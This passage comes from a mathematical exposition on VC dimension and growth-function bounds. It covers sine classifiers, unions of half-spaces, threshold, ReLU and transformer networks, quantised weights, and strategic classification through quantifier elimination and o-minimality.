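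To see this, take the inputs 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(m−1) and let ω = 2πu, with u between 0 and 1. Multiplying u by 2^i moves its binary point i places to the right, and the sine does not depend on the whole-number part. So sin(2π·2^i·u) is positive if the digit just after the moved point is 0 and negative if it is 1, as long as another 1 appears later. We can therefore write the labels we want into u, with the digit 0 for label 1 and the digit 1 for label 0, and add a final 1. For the labels 1, 0, 1 this gives u = 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16, so ω is 112.5 degrees. The inputs 1, 2 and 4 then give the angles 112.5, 225 and 450 degrees, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. Since this works for every m, the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

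Warren's theorem does not apply, because sin(ωx) is not a polynomial in ω. It has infinitely many zeros in ω, so even one input divides the parameter line into infinitely many cells. If we restrict ω to [0, 2π] and the inputs to [0, X], sin(ωx) has at most about 2X zeros for each input x, and counting cells gives an upper bound on d of roughly log X plus smaller terms. The inputs 1, 2, 4, … up to X show that d is at least ⌊log X⌋ + 1. The number of oscillations takes the place of the degree here, just as the frequency n of cos(nθ) is also its degree as a polynomial in cos θ.

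Parameter counts are also easy to manipulate. As Goldberg and Jerrum note, we can combine several real numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits. A class with k parameters then becomes a class with one parameter and the same VC dimension. The bound still holds because separating the digits requires either a much larger formula or an operation outside the polynomial setting, such as rounding down.

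If a computer stores each of the k parameters in b bits, the class has at most 2^(kb) hypotheses, so d ≤ kb for any test, including the sine. Goldberg and Jerrum call this bound unenlightening because it depends only on how the machine stores numbers, but it can be smaller than the bound from their theorem. For the ten-disk pattern, their theorem gives 17.5 bits per parameter, so its bound is much smaller than kb with 64-bit numbers but larger than kb with 8-bit numbers.

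### Uses in algorithm configuration and contrastive learning

In *algorithm configuration*, the parameters are an algorithm's settings and each input is a problem for the algorithm to solve. The aim is to use a sample of problems to choose settings that also work well on new ones. The label is 1 if the algorithm's loss on the problem is at least some threshold. Because losses are real numbers, the threshold may differ from problem to problem, and the analogue of the VC dimension is the *pseudo-dimension*, the largest number of problems that the class shatters for some choice of thresholds. The same cell-counting argument applies.

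Sakaue and Oki (2023), in *Generalization Bound and Learning Methods for Data-Driven Projections in Linear Programming*, study a method that shrinks large linear programs from n variables to r with a learned matrix of n·r entries. If the program has q constraints, their formula has

binom(q + 2r, 2r)·(q + 2r + 2)

polynomials of degree at most 2r + 1 for each problem, where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For q = 50 and r = 10, this is about 10¹⁹ polynomials, but its logarithm is only 63. The resulting bound on the pseudo-dimension is of order n·r²·log(q·r), so an exponential number of conditions costs only one extra factor of r, apart from the logarithm. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) applies the program version of the theorem to the tuning of gradient descent.

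In *contrastive learning*, an algorithm represents items such as images by points in space so that similar items lie close together. An example consists of three items x, y and z, and its label tells us whether x is more similar to y or to z. Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, treat the coordinates of all n items in r dimensions as parameters, so k = n·r. If f(x) is the point that represents x, the label is the sign of

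|f(x) − f(z)|² − |f(x) − f(y)|²,

which is a single polynomial of degree 2. The first theorem therefore gives d ≤ 2n·r·log(16e), or about 10.9·n·r. There is no logarithm of n or r, because s and D do not grow. Alon and colleagues prove that n·r is the correct order for r up to n. In higher dimensions it is n², which is enough even for arbitrary distance functions.

A logarithm appears if we measure distance as the sum of |f_i(x) − f_i(y)|^p over the coordinates i, with an odd p. Because of the absolute values, the polynomial depends on the ordering of the items along each coordinate. There are at most (n!)^r combinations of orderings, and once we fix one, every example again has a single polynomial of degree p. Taking the union over all combinations adds at most n·r·log n to the logarithm of the count, which matches the order of the upper bound of Alon and colleagues. Their lower bound is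 of order n·r, without the logarithm. When r is constant, they also improve the upper bound to order n, so in that case the logarithm is only an artifact of the proof.

Counting sign patterns can also miss information that makes learning easier. Suppose one of the two distances always exceeds the other by a factor of at least 1 + α. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, point out that including this factor in the polynomials changes only their coefficients. The number of polynomials, their degree and the number of variables stay the same, so the bound is still of order n·r. But when max(1/√n, 1/√r) ≤ α ≤ 1, the true VC dimension is of order n/α², which does not depend on the number of dimensions.

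To prove the upper bound, Arvanitakis and colleagues project the items onto a random line. If the original representation satisfies every example with the margin, some projection still satisfies at least a fraction 1/2 plus a constant times α of the examples. An arrangement of the items on a line has only n parameters, so for any set of more than a constant times n/α² examples, some labeling cannot be satisfied to that extent by any such arrangement. Therefore no representation in any number of dimensions can produce this labeling with the margin, and the class does not shatter the set.

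## Combining simple classifiers: unions of half-spaces and neural networks

Many classifiers combine simpler ones. A convex polygon with r sides is an intersection of r half-planes, and a neural network uses the outputs of some units as inputs to others. The product of the parts' growth functions bounds the growth function of the combined class. The resulting bound on the VC dimension contains the logarithm of the number of parts. Whether that logarithm is necessary for half-spaces remained an open question for almost thirty years.

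### The product rule

Let h₁, …, h_r be hypotheses from classes with growth functions Π₁, …, Π_r, and let a fixed rule turn the r labels h₁(x), …, h_r(x) into a single label. On m fixed points, the labeling of the combination depends only on the r labelings of its parts. Therefore

Π(m) ≤ Π₁(m)·Π₂(m)·…·Π_r(m).

If each part has a bound of the form C·m^k, the exponents add up, and so do the logarithms of the constants.

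For unions, the rule is "label 1 if at least one part has label 1". Suppose all r parts come from one class of VC dimension v ≥ 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, for m ≥ v,

Π(m) ≤ (em/v)^(vr).

This is the normalised form (A·m/k)^k with k = v·r and A = e·r. For r ≥ 2, A is above 4, and the solution of the normalised inequality gives

d ≤ 2v·r·log(er).

Blumer and colleagues proved the bound for unions and intersections in 1989, with 3r in place of er. The logarithm comes from the number of sets combined. For a union of r sets, v·r plays the role of the number of parameters, and each of these contributes about log r bits.

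The bound is also useful when the best union is hard to find. Given positive and negative examples in the plane, it is NP-hard to find the fewest axis-parallel rectangles that cover all the positive examples and avoid the negative ones. Blumer and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly takes the rectangle that covers the most uncovered positive examples. If r rectangles are enough, the algorithm uses at most r·ln m + 1. By the product rule, unions of that many rectangles have VC dimension of order r·log m·log(r·log m). This grows much more slowly than m, so a moderately larger sample makes up for the extra rectangles.

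### When the order of the pieces matters

Multiplying overcounts unions because it counts the same r sets once for each order. If the base class produces Q ≥ r labelings of the m points, there are at most φ(Q, r) ≤ (eQ/r)^r unions of up to r of these labelings. For v = 1, Q is at most m + 1, so the count is at most (e(m + 1)/r)^r. Here A no longer grows with r, and the VC dimension is at most proportional to r.

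For larger v, Q can be as large as (em/v)^v. The corrected count then has

A = e^(1 + 1/v)·r^(1 − 1/v),

so log A still contains (1 − 1/v)·log r. Ignoring the order removes half of the logarithm for v = 2 and a fifth of it for v = 5.

For some classes with v ≥ 2, d has no logarithmic factor. Unions of r intervals have d = 2r, and if the base class consists of all sets of at most v points, unions of r of them have d = v·r. Other classes need the logarithm. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018), in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*, recount that David Eisenstat and Dana Angluin settled most of the general question in 2007. Eisenstat and Angluin proved that d is at most r for v = 1. For v ≥ 5, they used a random construction to show that some classes reach the order v·r·log r. Eisenstat found such a class with v = 2 two years later.

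These set systems were abstract and built for the purpose, so it remained open whether the logarithm also appears for half-spaces, the case Blumer and colleagues had considered.

### Half-spaces in two and three dimensions

Unions and intersections of half-spaces have the same VC dimension. The complement of a union of half-spaces is an intersection of half-spaces, and exchanging the labels 0 and 1 does not affect shattering. (Whether the half-spaces include their boundaries makes no difference on a finite set.)

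Blumer and colleagues found that the VC dimension for r half-planes is exactly 2r + 1. To see the lower bound, suppose 2r + 1 points lie on a circle and we want to keep any given subset. The other points form runs around the circle, and a separate line can cut off each run. There are at most r runs, because r + 1 would need at least 2r + 2 points, so r half-planes are enough.

No set of 2r + 2 points can be shattered. If one point lies in the convex hull of the others, no convex set can exclude that point alone. Otherwise, the points are the corners of a convex polygon. Excluding every other corner then requires r + 1 lines, because a line that cuts off two of these corners also cuts off a corner between them that must be kept.

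For ten half-planes, the VC dimension is therefore 21, while the formula 2v·r·log(er) with v = 3 gives 285. Using the exact growth function of half-planes, m² − m + 2, in the product rule lowers the bound to 143. Most of the remaining excess is due to the product rule itself.

In three dimensions, David Dobkin and Dimitrios Gunopulos proved in 1995 that the VC dimension d of unions of r half-spaces is at most 4r. For l ≥ 4 dimensions, the best upper bound remained of order l·r·log r and the best lower bound of order l·r. Csikós and colleagues proved that d is of order l·r·log r for every l ≥ 4, although they report that researchers generally expected the lower bound to be the correct one.

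### The construction in four dimensions

Let l = 4 and let r be a power of two. The construction starts with boxes in the plane and uses a lemma from *New Lower Bounds for ε-nets* by Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach. For each j from 1 to log r, cut the unit square into 2r equal boxes of height 2^(−j) and width 2^j/(2r). Group the boxes of each shape into blocks of four, two wide and two high, and put the upper right box of every block into a family. The family has r/2 boxes of each shape, for a total of (r·log r)/2. For any subset of this family, there is a set of r points with exactly one point in each box of the subset and none in the family's other boxes.

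To find these points, we choose two diagonally opposite boxes in every block. We choose the pair containing the upper right box if that box belongs to the subset, and the other pair otherwise. Each row and column of a block then contains exactly one chosen box.

We start with the r chosen boxes of height 1/2. Each overlaps two boxes of the next shape, one above the other, which form a column of a block. Exactly one of them is chosen, so we keep only the part that overlaps it. After we repeat this for every shape, r small cells remain, each inside one chosen box of every shape. Since each row of a block also has only one chosen box, no two cells lie in the same chosen box. Placing one point in each cell therefore puts exactly one point in every chosen box and none in the other boxes.

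The next step exchanges points and boxes. After shifting everything so that all coordinates are positive, a point (q₁, q₂) lies in the box [x, x′] × [y, y′] exactly when

x ≤ q₁, 1/x′ ≤ 1/q₁, y ≤ q₂ and 1/y′ ≤ 1/q₂.

So we can represent each box by the point (x, 1/x′, y, 1/y′) in four dimensions, and each point by a four-dimensional box with one corner at the origin and side lengths q₁, 1/q₁, q₂ and 1/q₂. There are (r·log r)/2 points, and for any subset of them, the union of some r boxes contains exactly that subset.

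Half-spaces can replace these boxes. Stretch each axis so that any two consecutive coordinate values of the points differ by a factor of more than 4, and shrink each box until its sides b₁, …, b₄ are coordinate values of points. Then replace the box by the half-space

x₁/b₁ + x₂/b₂ + x₃/b₃ + x₄/b₄ ≤ 4.

A point in the box satisfies this inequality because each term is at most 1. A point outside the box has some coordinate x_i above 4b_i, so it violates the inequality. Unions of r half-spaces therefore shatter all (r·log r)/2 points.

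For larger l, the construction starts from boxes in ⌊l/2⌋ dimensions, each of which restricts only two neighbouring coordinates. It uses the same r points for all ⌊l/2⌋ − 1 pairs of neighbouring coordinates, which multiplies the number of shattered points by ⌊l/2⌋ − 1. The published version, *Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems* (Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii, 2019), adds that each point of the subset lies in exactly one of the half-spaces. The result therefore also holds if a point is labelled 1 when it lies in an odd number of half-spaces.

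The logarithm makes a noticeable difference only for large r. With 1,024 half-spaces, the construction shatters 5,120 points in four dimensions, while the VC dimension is 2,049 in the plane and at most 4,096 in three dimensions. With 16 half-spaces, it shatters only 32 points, fewer than the 33 possible in the plane. The upper bound for 1,024 half-spaces in four dimensions is about 117,000, so the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart even though the order of growth is known.

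### An exponent mistaken for a VC dimension

Half-spaces in l dimensions have a growth function of order m^l, so by the product rule, the growth function of unions of r half-spaces is of order at most m^(l·r). Csikós and colleagues, following Olivier Bachem's 2018 doctoral thesis, remark that several papers in learning theory falsely assume that the VC dimension is also of order l·r. The published version of their paper includes the remark but omits the word "falsely".

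The mistake affected bounds on *coresets*, which are small weighted subsets of a data set that can stand in for the whole set, for example in clustering. Csikós and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is of order l·r·log r, so the size bounds for three constructions they name, from 2011, 2013 and 2016, need an additional factor of log r. This invalidates a step in the derivation of the smaller sizes, but coresets of those sizes may still work.

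For realizable ERM, applying the growth bound directly gives a smaller sample bound than first converting it to a bound on the VC dimension. For unions of 100 half-spaces in four dimensions, with ε = δ = 0.01, the growth bound (em/5)^500 shows that about 2.1 million examples are enough. The same growth bound allows a VC dimension of up to 5,812, and using that value to compute a sufficient sample size gives about 16 million.

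### Polytopes with few vertices, and unions of lines

An intersection of r half-spaces is a polytope with at most r facets, or flat sides. Polytopes can also be described by their vertices, but the class of polytopes with r vertices is less well understood. Such a polytope in l dimensions can have on the order of r^⌊l/2⌋ facets, so the bound for intersections gives an upper bound of roughly l²·r^(l/2) on the VC dimension. Philip Long and Manfred Warmuth asked in 1990 whether the VC dimension is polynomial in l.

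Kupavskii (2020), in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*, proved that the VC dimension of r-vertex polytopes in l dimensions is at most 8l²·r·log r for l, r ≥ 3. The proof treats the l·r coordinates of the vertices as parameters and counts sign patterns. A point lies in the polytope exactly when it lies in a simplex spanned by some l + 1 of the vertices, and the signs of 2(l + 1) determinants show whether it lies in a given simplex. There are binom(r, l + 1) simplices, so each parameter contributes about l·log r bits. The best known lower bound is about l·r/3 for r ≥ 2l, and it is unknown whether the factor l·log r in the upper bound is necessary.

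The exact VC dimension is rarely known, even for small unions. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025), in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, studied hypotheses that label a point 1 if it lies on one of r lines in the plane. For one line d = 2, and they proved that d = 5 for two lines and d = 9 for three. The formula 2v·r·log(er) gives 19 for two lines and 36 for three. The exact values grow faster than in proportion to r, but three values are too few to show whether the growth involves a logarithm. The proofs are elementary and use essentially one geometric fact, that exactly one line passes through any two points. They also classified the largest shattered sets by which of their points lie on common lines, and found two types with five points and five types with nine.

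### Threshold networks

A *threshold unit* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so it is a half-space classifier. We consider a network with N such units and W weights, including the constants, in which every unit receives inputs only from the data and earlier units.

The product rule extends to this case, although the inputs of later units depend on the weights of earlier ones. Fix m data points. A first unit with W₁ weights has at most (em/W₁)^(W₁) labelings. For each of these, the next unit receives m fixed inputs, so with W₂ weights it has at most (em/W₂)^(W₂) labelings of its own. Continuing through the network, we multiply one such factor for every unit. For a given total W, the product is largest if all units have W/N weights, so

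Π(m) ≤ (e·N·m/W)^W for m ≥ W.

This is the normalised form with k = W and A = e·N. For N ≥ 2 it gives

d ≤ 2W·log(eN).

Since N is at most W, this is at most of order W·log W. Bartlett and colleagues credit the upper bound to Thomas Cover (1968) and to Eric Baum and David Haussler (1989), and the matching lower bound to Wolfgang Maass (1994).

Unions of half-spaces give another proof of the lower bound. A network with four inputs can compute a union of r half-spaces with r threshold units and one more unit that outputs 1 if any of them does. It has 5r weights in the first layer and r + 1 in the second, so W = 6r + 1. The four-dimensional construction shatters (r·log r)/2 points, which is of order W·log W. That is about (log r)/12 points per weight, so the network shatters more points than it has weights only when r exceeds 4,096.

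### Piecewise-linear networks

Most modern networks use units with graded outputs instead of threshold units. The *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network of L layers, the final layer has one unit, and the sign of its output is the label.

On a fixed input, once we know which ReLU units have positive sums, the network's output is a polynomial in the weights. A single formula for the whole network would need a condition for every combination of active units, and the number of combinations is exponential in N. The sign-pattern bound then gives d = O(W·N). Bartlett and colleagues get a better bound for networks with many units per layer by counting one layer at a time.

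Let layer i have u_i units, and let W_i be the number of weights in layers 1 to i. Suppose we have already fixed which units in the earlier layers are active on each of the m data points. The weighted sums in layer i are then m·u_i polynomials of degree at most i in W_i weights. By the sign-pattern bound, they have at most

2·(2e·i·m·u_i/W_i)^(W_i)

sign patterns. Each pattern fixes the active units in layer i, and we can move on to the next layer. The product over all layers bounds the number of labelings.

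Its exponent is W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L, which can be nearly L times as large as W. A weight in the first layer counts again in every later layer, because changing it also changes the sums there. In a threshold network it counts only once, since the later units receive only zeros and ones, and these stay the same until the first unit changes its label. Solving for the VC dimension gives

d = O(W·L·log W).

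For example, a network with 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units and one output unit has 91,001 weights. The exponent is 545,501, about six times the number of weights. The explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues is about 10.6 million, or 117 per weight. If the same network had threshold units, the bound 2W·log(eN) would be about 2.05 million, or 22.5 per weight.

For some networks, the factor L in the bound is necessary. The lower-bound construction stores n binary numbers with b digits each as weights in the first layer. Each input's label is one of these digits, as in Goldberg and Jerrum's binary-digit example, so the network shatters n·b inputs. The first layer selects the number, and the later layers extract its digits. All n numbers share these later layers, so n can be close to W.

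An earlier version, by Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir (1998), reads one digit at a time, so b is proportional to L and d is of order W·L. The improved construction reads g digits at once by testing which of 2^g equal intervals contains the number. Each such step takes five layers and about (11 + g)·2^g weights. With g = ½·log(W/L), these steps still leave most of the weights for storing numbers. The number of digits rises to order L·log(W/L), and

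d ≥ c·W·L·log(W/L)

for some constant c > 0.

The two bounds have the same order unless L is almost as large as W. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no ReLU network with W weights and L layers can compute the last digit of a number that has more than order L·log(W/L) digits, so this method cannot give a better lower bound.

If the units compute polynomials of degree two or more instead of linear pieces, the degree of the network's output can grow exponentially with depth. The upper bound becomes O(W·L² + W·L·log W), and the best known lower bound is still of order W·L·log(W/L).

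### Transformers

A *transformer*, the architecture of current language models, processes a sequence of T symbols. For each position, an attention step computes scores for other positions and collects information from those with high scores. The same weights apply at all positions, so the number of weights does not depend on T, but it is less obvious whether the VC dimension depends on T.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, answer this for hard attention, in which each position averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. For L layers, W weights and ReLU units between the attention steps, they prove

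d = O(L·W·log(TW)),

and for some architectures a lower bound of order L·W·log(TW/L). Their upper bound is another layer-by-layer count. To know which positions have the highest score, we need the signs of the differences between all pairs of scores. For each data point and each attention unit, this takes on the order of T³ polynomials. Because the number of polynomials appears only inside the logarithm, the factor T³ adds just 3·log T bits per weight and layer.

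The lower bound uses the sequence as a lookup table. With T = 1,025, the first 1,024 positions can hold all binary strings of length ten, so a weight that contains the address of one position determines ten labels. As in the ReLU construction, a single weight can store one address per layer. After each lookup, the network subtracts the address it used and rescales the rest to expose the next address.

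A language model may also write T′ intermediate symbols before its answer, a method called chain of thought. Yang and colleagues consider training data that include these symbols. A learner that returns any transformer consistent with all of them needs on the order of L·W·log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, apart from confidence and log(1/ε) terms. In the worst case, no learner can improve on this order by using the intermediate symbols differently.

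Transformers in practice use softmax attention, which weights positions by exponentials of their scores. As with sigmoid networks, the exponentials put the class outside the polynomial setting. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that for a fixed architecture the VC dimension is at most of order T⁴, where T is the number of positions. The bound has this order because each pair of positions contributes roughly one exponential, and the square of the total, T², enters the logarithm of the cell count.

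The result implies that no transformer of fixed size can compute every function that depends only on how often each of six symbols occurs in a sequence, even with different real weights for every length. These functions shatter a set of order T⁵ sequences, one for each combination of counts, and T⁵ eventually exceeds any multiple of T⁴.

Dooley and colleagues' best lower bound is of order T. It uses sequences of two symbols and gives each function its own *positional encoding* (the numbers that mark each position). Yang and colleagues keep the positional encoding fixed, so the contrast between log T and T does not by itself show that softmax attention is more flexible.

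### Weights with finitely many values

All these bounds allow arbitrary real weights, and the lower-bound constructions depend on this. The ReLU construction needs weights with on the order of L·log(W/L) bits. Hardware stores weights with fixed precision, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that researchers have trained language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

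*Quantised* networks, whose weights have few bits each, form a finite class with d ≤ b·W for b bits per weight, as *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) also notes. Depth and sequence length do not appear in this bound. For the ten-layer network with 91,001 weights, the upper bounds compare as follows:

| Weights and units | Upper bound on d | Per weight |
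|---|---|---|
| Real weights, ReLU | 10.6 million | 117 |
| Real weights, threshold units | 2.05 million | 22.5 |
| 16-bit weights, any units | 1.46 million | 16 |
| Weights −1, 0 or 1, any units | 144,000 | 1.58 |

For models with billions of weights, even the bounds for quantised networks require enormous samples. *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning* (Wu and Yang, 2026) puts the number of parameters in neural networks at about 10⁹ to 10¹³. For a network with 10¹⁰ weights of 16 bits each, the finite-class bound guarantees an error of at most 5% in the realizable case after about 2.2·10¹² labelled examples, for every ERM and every distribution. With three-valued weights, it requires about 2.2·10¹¹. If someone trains such a model on 100,000 labelled examples, the bound guarantees nothing about its error, which may still be small. The lower bounds show that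 some distribution requires this many examples, typically one concentrated on a shattered set with arbitrary labels. Photographs or sentences may follow a much easier distribution, and the training procedure may find networks that do better than the worst ERM. Wu and Yang describe VC bounds as not necessarily informative for deep learning.

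## Formulas with quantifiers and exponentials

The bounds for polynomial conditions apply when we can compute a label directly from the input and the parameters. Some classifiers instead assign the label 1 if a point with a certain property exists, and some use exponentials or logarithms. In many of these cases the exponent k can still be the number of parameters, but the constant C becomes larger or harder to calculate.

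Filmus and colleagues study an example called *strategic classification*. A university publishes an admission rule h, and applicants respond by retaking exams or hiring tutors. An applicant with features x can change them to any x′ in a set N_x of reachable points. The university therefore accepts this applicant exactly when

there exists x′ in N_x with h(x′) = 1.

This condition defines a new hypothesis, which labels the original features x. The new hypotheses together form the *strategic class*. The university wants to admit the students who will graduate, so it needs a rule whose strategic version has low error.

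### A learnable class that becomes unlearnable

Replacing each h with its strategic version can raise the VC dimension from 1 to infinity, even if people can move only a short distance and the inputs are on the real line.

Fix a number n, and let there be one hypothesis for each subset S of {1, …, n}. Let x_S be the decimal fraction whose j-th digit is 1 if j is in S and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis for S accepts only the points i + x_S with i in S. For S = {1, 3}, for example, x_S is 0.101 and the hypothesis accepts 1.101 and 3.101. The digits identify S, so no two hypotheses accept the same point. Shattering two points would require one hypothesis that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, so d = 1.

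Now suppose everyone can move by up to 1/3. The point i + 1/3 can reach i + x_S, because x_S lies between 0 and 1/9, but it can't reach an accepted point near any other whole number. The strategic hypothesis therefore accepts i + 1/3 exactly when i is in S, so the strategic class shatters all n such points. A single positive example was enough to identify S when nobody could move, but now each example shows only whether one number belongs to S.

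The argument works for every radius from 1/3 to 2/3, so we can scale copies of the construction for every n by powers of two and place them on separate stretches of the line. This gives a single class with d = 1 whose strategic class has infinite VC dimension for every radius. The growth function rises from m + 1 to 2^m. Filmus and colleagues prove this theorem and credit the coding idea to work by Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro on adversarial examples.

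Restricting the VC dimension of the reachable sets does not guarantee that the strategic class has finite VC dimension either. In another of their examples, each person can move only within the interval from one whole number to the next. These intervals are disjoint, so as a class they have VC dimension 1, but the strategic class has infinite VC dimension. A growth bound for the strategic class therefore has to use the formulas that define the hypotheses and the reachable sets.

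### Eliminating the quantifier

Suppose that polynomial conditions without quantifiers define both the hypotheses h_a and the reachable sets. The strategic class then has the formula

there exists y such that y is in N_x and h_a(y) = 1,

with the same k parameters a. *Quantifier elimination* replaces such a formula with an equivalent one that has no "there exists". Alfred Tarski proved that this is always possible for polynomial conditions over the real numbers.

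Half-planes provide an example that we can work out by hand. Let h_a accept y if a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + a₃ > 0. If everyone can move by the same distance, each strategic hypothesis is just another half-plane, and the class does not change. Filmus and colleagues consider a variant in which x₂ measures a person's resources, and a person can move by up to x₂ if x₂ is positive and not at all otherwise. Write p = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃. The largest value of the linear expression within distance x₂ of x is p + x₂·√(a₁² + a₂²). For positive x₂, this is above zero exactly when

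p > 0 or p² < x₂²·(a₁² + a₂²).

Eliminating the quantifier over y has added one condition and raised the degree in the parameters from 1 to 2. With k = 3, s = 2 and D = 2, the quantifier-free bound 2k·log(8e·D·s) gives d ≤ 38.

For the general case, let D bound both the number of polynomials in the two formulas and their degrees, and let the inputs lie in l-dimensional space. Filmus and colleagues use an elimination theorem from a textbook by Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy. For each input, the strategic label depends on the signs of at most D^(O(k·l)) polynomials in the parameters, each of degree at most D^(O(l)). For m inputs there are m times as many polynomials. The sign-pattern bound raises the product of their number and degree to the power k, so for some constant c

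Π(m) ≤ (c·m)^k · D^(O(k²·l)).

The exponent is still k, but log C is now of order k²·l·log D. By the standard lemmas, the VC dimension is O(k²·l·log D), and every realizable ERM succeeds with

O((k·log(1/ε) + k²·l·log D + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples. As ε goes to zero, k·log(1/ε) becomes the largest term, but at ordinary error rates k²·l·log D is larger. With k = 3, l = 2 and D = 10, and leaving out the constant hidden in the O-notation, the two terms are equal only at ε = 10^(−6).

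One of the two factors of k is probably unnecessary. It arises because the quantifier-free formula left after elimination is a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and the proof counts the polynomials in each alternative separately. In the standard elimination procedure, the alternatives are different sign conditions on one common family of D^(O(l)) polynomials. Counting this family once should reduce log C to O(k·l·log D).

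The factor l, however, is necessary for some classes. Suppose people can change every coordinate except the first. A hypothesis can then require y₂ = T_D(a₁), y₃ = T_D(y₂) and so on, where T_D is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree D. Each additional coordinate multiplies the degree in a₁ by D, because T_D(T_D(a)) is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree D². The fixed first coordinate can determine which parameter to use and which polynomial's sign becomes the label. As in the quantifier-free construction with Chebyshev polynomials, the class then shatters on the order of k·l·log D inputs, if D is large enough to allow for all the conditions in the formula.

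### O-minimality

Many reachable sets involve exponentials. If people's budget limits the sum of |x_i − y_i|^p and p is irrational, we need the identity |t|^p = exp(p·log |t|). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, contains logarithms. We can express these through exp, since z = log t means exp z = t. Once we allow exp, however, we can no longer eliminate every quantifier.

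Model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets formulas can define, gives another way to count labelings. The formulas here may use addition, multiplication, comparison, exp, real constants and quantifiers over real numbers. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the collection of sets they define is *o-minimal*. As in Krapp and Wirth's measurability result, the term means that every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals.

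Under a later test of Wilkie's, which *Towards Trans-Exponential O-minimal Expansion of (ℝ,+,·,0,1 <)* (2026) restates, such a proof requires a single bound for each set defined without quantifiers. The bound must limit how many connected pieces the set has on any line, plane or other flat subspace. Askold Khovanskii's theory of equations with exponentials provides these bounds.

The definition concerns only subsets of the line, but it also controls definable sets in higher dimensions. For any definable set, we can divide space into finitely many *cells* so that the set is a union of some of them. On the line, a cell is a point or an open interval. In the plane, it is either the graph of a continuous definable function over a cell on the line, or the region above, below or between such graphs. The unit circle and the vertical lines x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 divide the plane into 13 cells, and five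 of them make up the unit disk.

It follows that a class with one parameter has a linear growth function. For each input x, the set of parameters a that give x the label 1 has at most N boundary points, and the same N works for every x. With m inputs, at most m·N boundary points divide the parameter line, so there are at most 2m·N + 1 labelings. This is the same bound as for polynomials, with N in place of the number of roots.

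Hunter Johnson and Michael Laskowski extended this to k parameters by removing them one at a time. Fix all parameters except the last, and call its value c. Each of the m inputs has at most N boundary values for c, and the labeling stays the same as c moves between two neighbouring boundary values. To specify the labeling, we therefore only need to name a boundary value and state whether c is equal to it, just below it or just above it. We can name the boundary value by the input it belongs to and its position among that input's boundary values. One of the m inputs and one of at most 3N + 1 rules thus replace the real number c. (The extra rule covers the case with no boundary values.)

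The new rules are also definable, so the next parameter has its own uniform bound, and we can repeat the step. After k rounds, k sample points and one of finitely many rules determine the labeling, so Π(m) ≤ C·m^k. For intervals [a, b], this amounts to describing a labeling by the first and last sample points labeled 1.

The strategic class has a formula with the same k parameters, so the bound applies to it directly. Filmus and colleagues conclude that its VC dimension is finite and that its realizable ERM sample complexity is

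O((k·log(1/ε) + K + log(1/δ))/ε),

where K depends on the formulas for the hypotheses and the reachable sets. As ε goes to zero, k·log(1/ε) is eventually the largest term. At a fixed ε, K may be far larger, and the theorem then gives no usable number of examples. Nobody can calculate K from the proof, because Wilkie's argument shows that the number of boundary points is finite without giving a bound for it.

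### An explicit constant for existential formulas

To obtain an explicit constant, Filmus and colleagues restrict the formulas to *existential* ones, in which every quantifier is a "there exists" at the beginning. The conditions that follow may be polynomial equations and inequalities, or have the form z = exp w for two variables z and w. The size of such a formula has two measures:

- The *format* F is the number of free variables (inputs and parameters), plus the number of quantified variables, plus the number of conditions with exp.
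- The *degree* D is the sum of the degrees of all the polynomials, plus the number of conditions with exp.

If existential formulas of format F and degree D ≥ 2 define both the hypotheses and the reachable sets, the strategic class satisfies

Π(m) ≤ D^(γ(F)) · m^k

for a computable function γ. The VC dimension is then at most 2γ(F)·log D + 4k·log 4k, and the realizable ERM sample complexity is

O((k·log(1/ε) + γ(F)·log D + log(1/δ))/ε).

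Here too k·log(1/ε) is the largest term in the limit, while γ(F)·log D usually dominates at a fixed ε.

The proof first replaces exp with its restriction to an interval [−M, M]. Given any m inputs, it chooses one parameter vector for each labeling the class produces and, wherever a label is 1, values of the quantified variables that make the formula true. These are finitely many numbers, so they all lie in [−M, M] for large enough M, and the restricted formula produces the same labelings. Changing M only rescales the variables, which changes the coefficients but not the format or degree. A bound for the restricted formulas that does not depend on M therefore also holds for the original class.

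The restricted exponential is a *Pfaffian* function, a class that generalises polynomials. A function is Pfaffian if it is a polynomial in the variables and a chain of functions f₁, …, f_r, where each derivative of f_i is a polynomial in the variables and f₁, …, f_i. The exponential function forms a chain of length one because it is its own derivative. For restricted Pfaffian functions, Gal Binyamini and Nicolai Vorobjov proved a cell decomposition theorem that, for fixed F, bounds the number of cells and their complexity by polynomials in D. With this theorem, the argument of Johnson and Laskowski gives an explicit bound at every step.

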